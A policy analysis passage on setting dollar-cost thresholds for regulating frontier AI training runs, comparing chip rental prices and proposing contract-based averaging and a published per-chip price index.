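| Type of price | A 10^26 run on H100s costs $165 million under a one-year contract and $520 million at hyperscalers' posted prices |
| Date of the price | The same run on B200s costs $71 million at early March prices and $153 million at late April prices |
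| Activities included | The whole project uses about 2.2 times as much computing as the final run |
| Chips the developer makes itself | Gemini Ultra cost $30 million at ownership cost and $191 million at cloud prices |
| Yearly adjustment | After five years, $100 million in today's dollars stays the same under a consumer price index, or falls to $14 million if computing stays constant and gets cheaper at 49 percent a year |

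Prices from contracts of about a year are a better basis for legal thresholds than spot or posted rates, because more of the market uses these contracts and their prices are closer to what a developer would pay for a large training run. The law should require a price for the chip the developer used, because an average across all cloud compute would include old chips and small rentals that have little to do with frontier training.

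Using the average price over the previous 12 months would reduce the effect of a sudden spike. If B200s rented for $2.31 an hour in 11 of those months and $4.95 in the last, the average would be $2.53 and the run would cost $78 million instead of $153 million. The law should apply that average at the start of training and keep the result, so that a developer knows its duties before it commits the money.

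Chips that are rarely rented need a separate pricing rule. The regulator could price them at the rent of a GPU with the same measured training speed. Using the owner's posted cloud price would be risky, because a developer that also sells cloud compute, as Google does, could lower its measured cost by cutting a price that few customers pay.

Someone also has to publish the prices. A private index would need public rules, a fallback for months with too few transactions, and a replacement if its publisher shuts down. Alternatively, an agency could collect contract prices from cloud providers in confidence and publish one hourly rate per chip each quarter, as statistical offices do with other business prices. A developer could then calculate its cost by multiplying its logged chip-hours by the published rate, and an auditor with the same logs would get the same result.
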